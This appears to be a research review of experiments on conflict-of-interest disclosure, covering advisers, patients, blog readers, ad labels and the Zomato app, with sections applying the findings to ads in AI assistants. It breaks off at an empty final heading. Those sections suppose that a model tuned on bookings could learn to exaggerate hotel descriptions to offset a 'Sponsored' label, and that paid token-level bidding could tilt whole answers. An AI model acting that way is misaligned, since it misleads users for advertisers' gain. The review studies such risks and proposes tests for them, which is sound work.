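This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Once the analysis accounts for each adviser making many estimates, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 52 cents about 10% of the time. The 63-cent difference between the two conditions is more relevant, but judging by Deck and Tracy's standard errors, it isn't statistically significant either. The 52-cent gap is also small compared with the exaggeration of several dollars in the original experiment, so competition and ratings may have prevented most of the bias even with disclosure.

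### Does it matter whether anyone can spot the lie?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure are unrealistic. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Feedback then exposed them as liars, so a disclosed conflict in the next round looked especially damning. Church and Kuang's advisers also knew when their advice had to be wrong, and they were certain to be fined if the client had opted for the fine. A real doctor who takes a drug company's money is more likely to believe sincerely in the company's drug. That belief is hard to prove wrong, and the doctor may not suspect any bias. Cain and Banker conclude that disclosure looks good in these experiments because it deters deliberate lying, which is not the main problem in medicine.

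Cain is defending earlier work here, but the argument can be checked against the other experiments.

| Experiment | What advisers knew | What bad advice could cost them | Effect of disclosure on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar of coins | A broad range | Nothing | Increase |
| Dots, unavoidable conflict | The exact answer | Nothing | Increase |
| Hidden number, no fines | A narrower range | The client's investment | No clear change |
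| Hidden number, fines | A narrower range | The investment and a fine | Decrease |
| Koch and Schmidt's | A very narrow range | Their reputation, once feedback exposed them | Increase at first, later smaller or reversed |
| Two jars | What they could see in photographs | Their rating | Probably a small increase |

The dots experiment rules out a simple version of the argument, that advisers will be honest if they know the truth. Those advisers knew the exact answer, so any inflated figure was a deliberate lie, and disclosure still tripled the bias. But nobody in that experiment could catch or punish them, and Cain and Banker's argument is about getting caught. The experiments in the last two rows fit that argument well. In both, advisers had a reputation to lose. Disclosure helped where feedback exposed false advice, and seems to have hurt a little where advisers could always say that they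 had misjudged a jar of coins. Still, these experiments differ in many other ways, and a proper test would vary only how easily clients can prove a lie.

This criticism applies in part to the results on refusing a conflict, even though they don't depend on catching anyone. Advisers who took the conflict knew the right answer and were paid only if the other person overestimated it by at least 100, so accepting the deal came close to deciding to lie. A doctor who accepts a consulting fee, or a company that starts selling ads, can sincerely intend to keep giving honest advice. Disclosure may deter far fewer people from accepting a conflict that feels harmless.

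### From human advisers to AI companies

The advisers in all these experiments were people, mostly writing down numbers for strangers. What follows about AI systems and AI companies is inference.

A language model could exaggerate more under a "Sponsored" label even if guilt and relief from it play no role. If the label reduced a hotel's bookings, a model tuned to produce bookings could learn to write more glowing descriptions that make up for the loss, which would look like strategic exaggeration. The same could happen to ads that a model writes, such as those in Google's AI Mode, but not to ChatGPT's own answers if OpenAI keeps bookings and clicks out of their training, as its promise of answer independence implies. Researchers could test the idea by tuning two copies of a model on bookings, one with the label and one without, and comparing how they describe the same hotel.

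Moral licensing could affect the people who write the model's instructions and set its revenue targets, who could easily excuse a pushier sales pitch on the grounds that users can see the label. Cain's dissertation argues, from research on group behavior, that groups of advisers may be more selfish than individuals because their members cooperate at outsiders' expense. That is also an extrapolation, and the direct evidence for licensing is mixed even for individuals. If Sah and Loewenstein are right that licensing fades when people choose the conflict themselves, the executives who decided to sell ads should be less prone to it. An engineer who later joins the advertising team may see the conflict as part of the job, which is closer to the situation in the experiments where disclosure made advisers more biased.

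A company can also refuse the conflict of interest, as most of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did and as Anthropic has by keeping ads out of Claude. Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that disclosure deters companies, though. OpenAI labelled its ads and still ran them, and it had far more to gain than the few dollars at stake in the dots experiments.

Two differences between an AI company and a human adviser have opposite effects. The first is that the company can learn much faster than its users. Cain points out that advisers with many clients are better able to learn from feedback, including how to manipulate people. The company can compare clicks with and without a label across millions of conversations, while few travellers get such feedback.

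The second difference is that an assistant is easier to check. An auditor can run it on the same question with and without an advertiser's money, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice to see whether a drug company's money changes the treatment. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers gave the least biased advice when they faced both disclosure and fines. A provider would be in much the same position if it risked a penalty for a large difference between the assistant's two answers.

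## Experiments on how people respond to a disclosed conflict

People respond to a disclosed conflict less predictably than the simple account of the user's error assumes. In that account, they discount the advice, and what matters is whether they discount it by the right amount. In some experiments, disclosure made people trust the adviser more. In others, they trusted the adviser less but followed the advice anyway, or rejected good advice. Patients in a large hospital trial learned of the conflict and carried on as before.

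### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

The clearest evidence that disclosure can raise trust comes from studies of blogs. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports five experiments and a field study. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of the author's own research, describes how the studies worked. People aged 18 to 24 read a post by a popular blogger called Carly on making a small apartment seem bigger. The post praised Apartment Guide, a website for finding a place to rent. Some readers also saw a disclosure in large bold type that Apartment Guide had sponsored the post and paid Carly to review its site.

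Those readers were more willing to share the post, click the link and take Carly's advice. They also trusted Carly more, especially as an expert. Presumably they took the payment as a sign that a company thought Carly's opinion was worth paying for.

Readers don't seem to have given the disclosure much thought, since fewer than half could recall it afterwards. In a further experiment, the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. Only these readers saw Carly as more biased, and they found the post less persuasive than readers who weren't asked to do this. But they often still found it at least as persuasive as people who had seen no disclosure, so careful thought mostly removed a boost that the disclosure had created.

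The field study covered more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 posts disclosed a conflict, and these drew warmer comments than the rest. The difference is weak evidence that disclosure causes trust, because bloggers may have accepted sponsorship mainly for products that their readers already liked. With so few disclosures, the comparison group probably also contained many hidden ads.

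*Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* reports a contrasting result from another blog experiment, with 133 people. Readers who realised from a disclosure that a post was advertising became more sceptical and thought less of the brand. The two results could both be right if disclosures backfire with people who skim them but work with people who understand them. Neither experiment shows whether the advertised product was a good choice for the readers.

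Patients facing a much more serious decision responded similarly. Medical specialists tend to favour the treatment they provide. The University of Utah's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) cites a survey in which 79% of surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had localised prostate cancer, while 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. Some surgeons warn patients about this bias. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel studied how these warnings affect patients in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (2016).

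One study analysed transcripts of 219 consultations at four hospitals for US military veterans. In 35 of them, the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, and 25 of those patients (71%) chose surgery. Of the 184 patients who heard no such admission, 47 (26%) chose it. The two groups hadn't differed significantly in their preferences beforehand. But the surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so the admission may explain only part of the gap.

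To isolate the effect of admitting a bias, the researchers showed video clips of an actor playing a surgeon to 447 men who didn't have prostate cancer. Of the men who heard the surgeon admit a bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with about 65% of the others. The gap was much smaller than in the hospitals, but here the admission caused it. The men at least partly understood the warning, since 66% of those who heard it thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of those who didn't. They still chose surgery more often, which Sah attributes to greater confidence in the surgeon's expertise.

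The actor's wording may explain much of that confidence. The surgeon in the video admitted a bias and then added, "I know more about surgery than radiation." The line came from a real consultation, but it combines a warning with a claim to expertise, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two persuaded people. A doctor who discloses a payment from a drug company makes no such claim. Surgery and radiation also have similar five-year results, so we can't say that the men chose badly.

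### Following advice they trust less

People who take in a disclosure usually trust the advice less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes follow the advice anyway.

In the first of six experiments, the researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B, and then rolled a die for a prize. The top prize in lottery A was a $20 Amazon voucher. Lottery B offered only chocolate bars, a can of cola and $5 gift cards. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. B was close to a dominated option, since only one or two numbers on the die arguably won a better prize in B than in A.

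Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they got a die roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some had to disclose this to the chooser in writing. The chooser saw the full list of prizes and then chose while the adviser watched.

When the adviser had no conflict, 93% of choosers picked lottery A. When the adviser had a conflict, 42% of choosers picked B, the worse lottery, if the conflict was undisclosed, and 76% did if it was disclosed. Advisers recommended B at similar rates, 77% without disclosure and 88% with it, and chance could easily explain the difference. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, and those who saw the disclosure were less pleased with their choice.

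The researchers attribute this effect to pressure to comply. A disclosure meant as a warning can come across as a request to pick B because the adviser benefits. They compare this to meeting a beggar, whom many people would cross the street to avoid but find hard to refuse face to face. Choosers who received the disclosure reported a stronger wish to help the adviser and more discomfort about rejecting the recommendation. But they answered these questions after choosing, so some may have been explaining their choice to themselves.

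Two of the follow-up experiments tested obvious objections. One raised the stakes with a top prize of $50, and disclosure increased the share of choosers who picked the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. The other gave the adviser some real expertise by including a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, and disclosure increased the share from 55% to 82%.

Some choosers may have picked lottery B out of generosity to a stranger. In the pilot test, people said they would pay about $30 on average for lottery A and $10.50 for lottery B. A chooser who picked B therefore gave up about $19.50 in value, but the adviser gained a roll of either die, worth about $30, so the two gained overall. Choosers could know about the adviser's gain only if the adviser disclosed the conflict. Sah and colleagues reply that the choosers didn't seem happy to give, since they liked their advisers slightly less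 and regretted their choices more. Their better argument comes from experiments in which choosers could be just as generous but felt less pressure.

Sah describes a second source of pressure, insinuation anxiety. Turning down advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation that the adviser is biased, and many people want to avoid that. In one experiment, 112 people imagined being an arthritis patient and listened to a recording of a doctor who recommended a clinical trial. When the doctor mentioned a referral fee from the drug's manufacturer, trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, and worry that the doctor would feel accused of bias rose from 2.41 to 3.13.

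But disclosure did not make these participants, who only imagined being patients, more likely to follow the advice. In two larger experiments with imagined doctors, it made people less likely to follow it, as a warning should. The pressure seems to outweigh the distrust only when the adviser is real.

The same researchers found such a case on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man in business dress offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey, then let them swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would get a small bonus, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less.

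This result has limits. The lottery paid $4.72 on average, so following the advice cost a passenger only 28 cents. One man made all the recommendations, and he knew when he was disclosing a conflict. The increase came entirely from women, which the researchers hadn't predicted. With disclosure, the share of women choosing the lottery rose from 15% to 47%, while the share of men went from 32% to 29%. Across all passengers, the rise in insinuation anxiety narrowly missed statistical significance, so the ferry experiment is weaker evidence for that explanation than for the finding that disclosure can increase compliance.

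### Removing the adviser from the decision

If pressure to comply comes from facing the adviser, it should weaken when the disclosure comes from somebody else or the adviser leaves. Three of the die-roll experiments tested this. The table gives the share of choosers who picked the worse lottery in each of the six experiments. The shares are of all choosers, including those whose adviser had recommended the better lottery.

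| Experiment | No disclosure | Disclosure by a third party | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 42% | Not tested | 76% |
| Higher stakes | 30% | Not tested | 75% |
| Written note to the chooser | Not tested | 53% | 75% |
| Note, varying what the adviser knew | Not tested | 60% if the adviser knew of the note, 43% if not | 77% |
| Choice in private | 12% | Not tested | 42% |
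| Choice in public, then a private chance to change it | 21%, then 21% | Not tested | 71%, then 41% |
| Mystery prize | 55% | Not tested | 82% |

The two rows on private choices come from one experiment. In the experiments with a note, the researchers told choosers about the conflict in writing and asked them not to mention it to the adviser. Choosers trusted the advice about as little as when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but they felt less pressure and made the better choice more often. They did best when they knew the adviser was unaware of the note. In that case, choosing lottery A couldn't look like a refusal to help.

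These results are evidence against pure generosity as the explanation, because picking B helped the adviser just as much whoever disclosed the conflict. They don't show whether third-party disclosure protects people, because neither experiment with a note included choosers who received no disclosure. The nearest comparison is with the first experiment, which offered slightly different prizes. In that experiment, 53% of choosers followed a recommendation of B from an adviser with an undisclosed conflict, compared with 52% of choosers who read the note in the later work. This rough comparison suggests that the note avoided the extra harm of face-to-face disclosure but protected people no better than no disclosure.

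Time and privacy also helped. Of the choosers who followed disclosed advice and took B while the adviser was present, 43% switched to A once the adviser left. Nobody in the group without disclosure changed their mind. This supports cooling-off periods, which let customers cancel after the salesperson has gone.

Disclosure led to worse choices even when people decided in private. When choosers decided alone from the start, 12% picked the worse lottery without disclosure, compared with 42% when the adviser had personally disclosed the conflict. They had just met the adviser, who would learn of their decision days later by whether a $5 voucher arrived. Some may still have felt pressure or wanted the adviser to get the voucher.

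### Turning down good advice

In the die-roll experiments the advice was mostly bad, so distrust was justified. But a conflicted adviser may also give good advice. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 people in total, on how people respond to disclosure when the advice is good.

In the first experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries presented as investment portfolios, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. An adviser recommended the better one and told some participants that this choice would earn the adviser a $10 bonus. That choice was better for both the adviser and the participant, so there was no bias to correct.

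Disclosure nevertheless raised the share of participants who wanted a different adviser from 14% to 33%, and lowered the share who took the better portfolio from 93% to 85%. The portfolios differed by $4 on average, so this drop of eight percentage points cost participants only about 32 cents each. Even among participants who could see every possible prize, and so could check the advice themselves, the share who chose the worse portfolio rose from 4% to 13%.

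Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. They argue that people judge the adviser's character as well as the advice, and wonder what sort of adviser gets into a position with a conflict of interest, a doubt that good advice doesn't remove. In a second experiment, each participant was told that an adviser had divided $10 between the two of them, and could accept the unknown share or take a guaranteed sum instead. On average, participants relied on the adviser until the guaranteed sum exceeded $3.69 when the adviser's bonus was not disclosed, and $3.13 when it was. The penalty also appeared when the adviser seemed to disclose the bonus voluntarily, with the share of participants who wanted a new adviser rising from 27% to 50%.

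The results of the fourth experiment, with 541 people, were more favourable to disclosure. This time the adviser earned the bonus only if the client chose the worse portfolio. When advisers recommended that portfolio, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted a new adviser from 32% to 56%. When they gave up their chance of a bonus by recommending the better one, the share was 19% without disclosure and 20% with it. Sah and Feiler think that clients' respect for an adviser who had put them first cancelled out the usual penalty.

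Disclosure helped clients tell the two kinds of adviser apart. The gap between the advisers in the share of clients who wanted to leave was 13 percentage points without disclosure and 36 with it. Clients could tell them apart because the disclosure named the option that paid the adviser. A traveller who reads only that an assistant "may earn commissions" can't make that distinction. If the assistant marked each hotel that paid a commission and then recommended one that didn't, the traveller would have some reason to trust the recommendation.

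Sah and Feiler also report that the penalty shrinks when people learn that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. In a fifth experiment, they told some participants that the researchers had assigned the bonus without giving the adviser a choice. Many conflicts in medicine and finance are also outside the adviser's control, since doctors and bank employees often can't choose how their employers pay them.

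### A letter before the appointment

Based on these findings, Sah recommends that someone other than the adviser make the disclosure, that it come before the advice and be easy to understand, and that people be able to decide in private and reconsider. Rose, Sah and colleagues ran a hospital trial at Cleveland Clinic that followed much of this advice.

The trial covered just over 1,900 patients at two outpatient clinics. All received a letter about their upcoming appointment. The hospital also told some of them, chosen at random, that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth at least $20,000, and explained the risks and benefits of such relationships. The researchers had preregistered the trial and tested the wording on patients beforehand.

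In a survey after the appointment, 57% of patients knew about their doctor's conflict, a good result for a single letter. By comparison, Sah mentions another study in which only 8% of participants found their own doctor's entry on a public website of industry payments. But the letter made no significant difference to patients' trust in the doctor or the hospital, or to how many missed or cancelled their appointments. The trial was large enough to detect even small changes in trust. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

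Sah suspects motivated reasoning, in which patients look for reasons to keep trusting a doctor they need. This fits earlier research, cited by Sah and colleagues, in which many patients accepted that conflicts might influence doctors in general but few could imagine them influencing their own doctor. Finding another doctor also takes effort, especially for someone who is ill. A less worrying explanation is that a company's payment may have nothing to do with a particular patient's treatment, in which case the patient is right to ignore it. Sah reports results on trust and attendance, but not on whether patients received or accepted worse treatment, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

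Either way, the letter avoided the perverse effects seen in the other experiments but changed almost nothing. Sah concludes that disclosure will help more if people can easily switch to an adviser without a conflict. A second opinion is an easier version of the same remedy, but in other experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who knew that their clients might consult somebody else gave more biased advice.

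Users of AI assistants can get a second opinion more easily than patients can. A traveller can ask an assistant without ads the same question in about a minute and doesn't have to explain why to anyone, but this helps only if the label prompts the traveller to do it.

### When the adviser is software

Whether these results carry over to AI assistants depends on why people responded as they did.

Pressure to comply should be much weaker with software. It arises when someone wants to help the adviser, or worries about what the adviser will think. A traveller who ignores a Hilton ad in ChatGPT deprives two large companies of a little money, and nobody is standing there looking disappointed. Insinuation anxiety should fade for the same reason. Few patients would ask a surgeon whether money had influenced the recommendation, but a traveller can ask an assistant whether the hotel paid, and then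 ask for three hotels that didn't. (Whether the assistant answers correctly is another matter.)

The die-roll experiments partly support this. Choosers made better decisions when a third party disclosed the conflict and, separately, when they could choose in private. None of the six experiments combined these two conditions, as an ad label in a chat window does. Some harm remained when people chose in private, but it could have come from sympathy for a person they had just met, and people have less reason to sympathize with software.

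A provider's wording could bring back some of the pressure. "Sponsored" only states a fact, while a line such as "booking through this link helps keep the assistant free" discloses the same interest but also asks for a favour, much as the adviser's statement seemed to do in the die-roll experiments. A small family hotel might get more sympathy than a chain. Refusing might also feel slightly rude when the assistant has a warm voice and remembers earlier conversations, even to someone who knows it is software.

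The expertise effect can occur whenever a reader glances at a disclosure and takes it as a good sign, regardless of anyone's feelings. Chats usually show disclosures as the blog experiments did, as a short label amid a lot of more interesting text. But readers of a chat may not draw quite the same inference. A company that pays a blogger seems to vouch for the blogger's judgement, whereas few people will conclude from a Hilton ad that ChatGPT knows a lot about hotels. They may instead conclude that Hilton is a solid company. Wording again matters, because "our travel partner" suggests inside knowledge in a way that "Ad" doesn't.

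Users could also distrust good advice from an AI assistant, since people judge the character of companies as well as of individuals. A provider that chose to sell ads can't use the excuse that reduced the penalty in Sah and Feiler's experiment. Some users may still distinguish the assistant from the company and feel that the assistant had no say.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving people the same recommendation from a person, a chatbot or a plain list, with and without a disclosure. If the cause is social pressure, disclosure should increase compliance with the person's advice and have little or no effect on compliance with the list. If people read disclosure as a sign of expertise, it could increase compliance in all three cases, and the increase should shrink when they have to think about what the disclosure means.

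## Evidence from ad labels in search results, articles and social media

Most labelled ads don't involve an adviser, so research on ad labels mostly avoids the social pressure of the die-roll experiments. It also tests real labels in formats that people see every day, and one experiment followed more than 260,000 users. Much of this research examines the first of the four steps, whether people notice the label.

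### How many people recognise a labelled ad

Advertisers call an ad "native" when it copies the look of the content around it, as paid search results and sponsored articles do. Many people have trouble spotting these ads even when they are labeled. *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) reviews several attempts to measure this. In a survey by Franklyn and Hyman, 42% of people understood the difference between paid and unpaid search results, and in a second survey 36% did. When Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users an advertorial (an ad written in the style of an article) labeled "sponsored content", 27% thought a reporter or an editor had written it.

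*Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a much bleaker figure, that only 9% of people identify advertorials. Both results could be right, because readers who don't attribute an article to a journalist may still not realise that a company paid for it. Recognition rates depend a lot on the ad and on how researchers ask the question.

In December 2017, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, published the results of a study it had commissioned on whether people recognise online ads. *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018), a summary by the law firm DWT, describes the method. Participants viewed four pages of search results and four pages with native ads, half of them on a computer and half on a phone. One group saw the pages roughly as they had appeared online, and the other saw versions with clearer labels.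 The researchers used each person's comments, mouse movements, eye movements and interview answers to judge whether they had recognised the ads.

The clearer labels raised ad recognition by 21 percentage points, a large gain for changes as simple as darker text, and the gains were similar for search ads and articles. But many participants still missed ads, especially those that closely resembled the articles around them or ran in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. The sample was also tiny, with 24 people seeing the original ads and another 24 seeing the modified ones, according to MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures*.

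Some participants made the opposite mistake and thought any search result that promoted a business was an ad. They would get a perfect score in a study that counted only correctly identified ads, even though they can't tell paid results from unpaid ones. If they discount all these results equally, the label hasn't helped them choose among them.

### Recognition without much persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 61 papers on paid content in films, games, articles, blogs and social media. Disclosure affected what people recognised much more than what they intended to do.

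| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Finding the source or message credible | −0.13 |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

If half of all participants saw a disclosure and half recognised the ad, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 63% recognised it with a disclosure and 37% without one. On the same assumptions, 49% of people with a disclosure would intend to buy, compared with 51% without one. The figure for intentions is based on about 138,000 participants, far more than the others. These are averages, and most of the effects varied between studies by much more than chance would explain.

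Eisend and colleagues then modelled how disclosure affects opinions. Recognising an ad made people more likely to remember the brand but had no clear effect on whether they liked it. They liked the brand less when they also understood that somebody was trying to persuade them. The model combines correlations from different studies, so the order of these steps is partly assumed. However, it fits the blog experiments in which only readers who thought about the disclosure became warier.

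One reason for the weak effect on choices may be that many people never see the label. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found that few people notice disclosures, although those who do generally realise that they are looking at persuasion. MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* reported on a 2025 meta-analysis that found no significant direct effect of disclosure on marketing outcomes. This is good news for advertisers, but it suggests that labels may do little to protect users from ads that steer them toward poor choices.

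Eisend and colleagues found that labels improve recognition of advertising less among children and adolescents than among adults. In *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge*, a disclosure helped middle adolescents recognise advertising, which slightly lowered their opinion of the brand, but it did not have this effect on younger adolescents' opinions. Labels may even backfire. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* cites research in which children ate more of an unhealthy food promoted by an influencer if they saw a disclosure.

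### The restaurant app

The best evidence that ordinary labels work well enough comes from an experiment Sahni and Nair ran with Zomato, a restaurant-search company that had never shown ads in its Android app. Over about six weeks in 2014, they randomly divided 265,975 users in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East into six groups of about 44,000. One group saw no ads. The other five saw the same paid listings in the same positions among the ordinary search results, and only the labelling differed. The ads came from 622 restaurants that were already advertising on Zomato's website.

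Sahni and Nair reasoned that if an ordinary label deceives people, those who see it should behave like people who see the ad with no label. If the label works, they should behave like people who see the ad with a bright, hard-to-miss highlight around it. The table shows how often users responded to an advertised restaurant during their first session.

| What users saw | Clicked the ad | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
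|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | – | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Ad without a label | 0.47% | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Label "Ad" | 0.51% | 1.15% | 0.068% |
| Label "Sponsored" | 0.47% | 1.17% | 0.052% |
| Label "Ad", highlighted | 0.52% | 1.14% | 0.047% |
| Label "Sponsored", highlighted | 0.57% | 1.26% | 0.058% |

Users who saw an ordinary label called about as often as users who saw a highlighted one, and significantly more often than users who saw no label. Sahni and Nair reported no evidence of deception. The ads also didn't seem to rush users into a choice. About 85% of people who clicked an ad went on to look at other restaurants. Nearly all the extra calls came from people who saw the ad, kept browsing, and later opened the restaurant's page from its ordinary listing.

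These results seriously challenge the inference that labels fail because few people recognize them. The recognition studies relied on what people told a researcher, while the app recorded what they did when they wanted dinner. Calls are a reasonable stand-in for purchases, since 81% of callers in a sample of 1,033 recorded calls wanted to order, book or otherwise buy something.

The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled because the FTC's researchers counted everyone who missed an ad, including people who would never have bought anything, while the app experiment captures only the few who act. Sahni makes this distinction in an interview with Waikar (2018), saying that "people who respond to the ad can spot this kind of advertising".

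The experiment is less precise than its size suggests. People call any one restaurant so rarely that the rate for unlabelled ads corresponds to only about 23 calls. Highlighting made no significant difference, but the best estimate is that it reduced calls by 15%. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 44% drop to a 13% rise. A large drop could mean that many callers had overlooked the ordinary label, so although Sahni and Nair found no deception, they can't rule out a fair amount of it.

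### When a label attracts customers

Surprisingly, the table shows that labels increased calls in Sahni and Nair's *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2016). The four labelled groups together had a call rate of 0.055%, 77% higher than the rate for the same ads without a label. If labels worked simply by catching the eye, the highlight should have increased calls further, but it didn't.

Sahni and Nair's explanation draws on the economist Phillip Nelson's argument in the 1970s that paying for advertising can be a sign of quality. Suppose an ad costs $100 and brings in ten new diners, and the restaurant makes $8 on each meal. A bad restaurant that nobody visits twice makes $80 and loses money on the ad. A good one whose new diners each come three times makes $240. If only good restaurants find advertising worthwhile, diners can sensibly treat the word "Ad" as a recommendation. Payment is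 a sign of the restaurant's quality in this explanation, whereas readers in the blog experiments seemed to take it as a sign of the blogger's expertise.

Several other results fit this explanation. A sign of quality should matter most to people who know little about the restaurants. Among users searching outside their usual city, labels more than doubled visits to advertisers' pages, from 0.71% to 1.73%, though the lower figure represents only about ten visits. Labels did not significantly change visits among other users. Restaurants with few ratings also gained more from a label than restaurants with many.

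Newer, pricier and higher-rated restaurants were more likely to advertise. Two years later, Sahni and Nair looked up 400 restaurants and found 283 still listed. Among restaurants that had started with the same rating, those that had advertised now scored 0.18 points higher. Diners who took the ad label as a good sign were therefore probably right on average.

Labels may have improved people's choices. When the ads had no labels, calls shifted towards restaurants with lower ratings, although the overall change in the kinds of restaurants people called narrowly missed statistical significance. This is some of the most favourable evidence for disclosure in the research, because it concerns the last of the four steps and not just the first. However, the study did not measure whether diners enjoyed their meals.

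Orhun (2016), who discussed the work at an FTC conference, questioned the explanation that labels signal quality, because the label clearly increased calls only among people who reached the restaurant's page from an ordinary listing, not among those who clicked the ad. Too few people may have clicked the ad to show a clear effect. The share of ad-clickers who called did rise, from 1.7% to 2.8%, but the lower figure represents about six calls. Orhun also noted that ordinary listings may sit lower in the results, so people who reach them may differ from people who click an ad near the top. This is a bigger problem for the claim that clicks hardly matter than for the comparison between labelled and unlabelled ads, which were assigned at random.

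A larger experiment supports the idea that people can find ads useful. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed a test on 3.3 million people in the United States, in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of them. Users' behaviour suggested that they preferred more prominent ads. As on Zomato, newer sites were more likely to advertise. The test varied the prominence of ads, not their labels, but it suggests that someone who recognises an ad and clicks on it anyway may be making a good decision.

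An ad label is a good sign only if better sellers advertise more. A hotel in a tourist city has less to lose by advertising a poor room than a restaurant with regular customers has by advertising a bad dinner, because the hotel's guests may never return anyway. Sahni and Nair warn against applying their Zomato findings to paid articles, or to ads that have little to do with what the user is looking for. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found more than 10,000 instances of ads on 193 news sites that led to suspicious advertorials, 44% of them on sensitive subjects such as health products. A reader who took "Sponsored" as a mark of quality in those ads would choose badly, but the researchers were looking for deceptive pages, so their results don't describe the average advertiser.

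### Wording, position and contrast

The wording of an ad label matters, though perhaps less than advertisers and regulators assume. Sahni and Nair describe an experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist in which 723 people searched the web with different labels on the ads. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on ads about 25% less than people who saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads", and they reported more accurately afterwards how many ads they had clicked. Edelman and Gilchrist object that "sponsored" leaves out who the sponsor is, so it informs only people who already know what it means.

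Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 American adults one of 12 versions of a news page with a paid article. People were more likely to recognise the article as an ad when its label included the word "advertising" or "sponsored", and those who recognised it generally thought less of it. In pooled data, Eisend and colleagues also found that the word "advertising" improved recognition, and that explicitly mentioning the sponsor's intent helped people understand that the content was meant to persuade them. But on Zomato, "Ad" and "Sponsored" had practically the same effect on calls to restaurants. OpenAI's switch from "Sponsored" to "Ad" in ChatGPT therefore probably matters less than a switch to "Paid Advertisement" would.

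Position and contrast probably matter too. In the FTC study, the clearer versions had the label directly above the ad or to its left, instead of below it or in the top right-hand corner. They also used dark text on a light background and set the ad apart with a border or a different colour. The researchers couldn't tell which of these changes helped, because they made them all together and changed the wording as well. People also spent 21% less time looking at the ads in the clearer versions. The drop was unrelated to ad recognition, and the FTC couldn't explain it.

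In the studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled, people trusted the content less when the disclosure came at the end than when it appeared during the content, perhaps because they felt fooled. For video, Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words.

Advertisers with something to hide use design and wording to make disclosures less effective. Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected 186,000 links over five months from ads on news sites around the world. On the pages they identified as suspicious, small type, colour and awkward placement made the legal disclosures hard to spot, and the disclosures were often written in more difficult language than the surrounding text. A rule that only requires a label would do little about pages like these.

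Researchers know less about how people respond to a label they have seen many times. They might get better at recognising it, or they might stop noticing it. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm to opinions of brands in later years, which could mean that people had become used to it. Sahni and Nair counted only the first ad that each user saw, in an app that had never carried ads before, so their results don't show how people respond to a familiar label, which is what daily users of an assistant will soon be seeing.

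### What changes in a chat

The app results apply best to ads like the Hilton box below ChatGPT's answer, but a traveller who sees that box has fewer alternatives to compare it with than an app user has. In the labelled groups on Zomato, people who called an advertised restaurant had scrolled past an average of 69 listings between seeing the ad and calling. An assistant might name three hotels or only one, and if the traveller asks for more, the same assistant chooses those too.

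Zomato's users could also check an advertiser's ordinary listing, which had ratings and reviews from other diners, and most of the extra calls came through those listings. Users of an assistant have no such listing to check when a promotion appears inside an answer.

It also becomes hard to say where the ad begins. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs that researchers have proposed for ads in generated answers. In one, advertisers bid for a place in the answer, such as a paragraph, and the provider can still put a border around it. In the other, advertisers bid to change the model's probability of picking each word. The whole answer may then favour whoever paid, with no separate part to highlight or put a label beside. The provider could put "Sponsored" above the whole answer, but that wouldn't tell the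 traveller which hotels had paid.

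## Experiments with labelled promotion in chatbots

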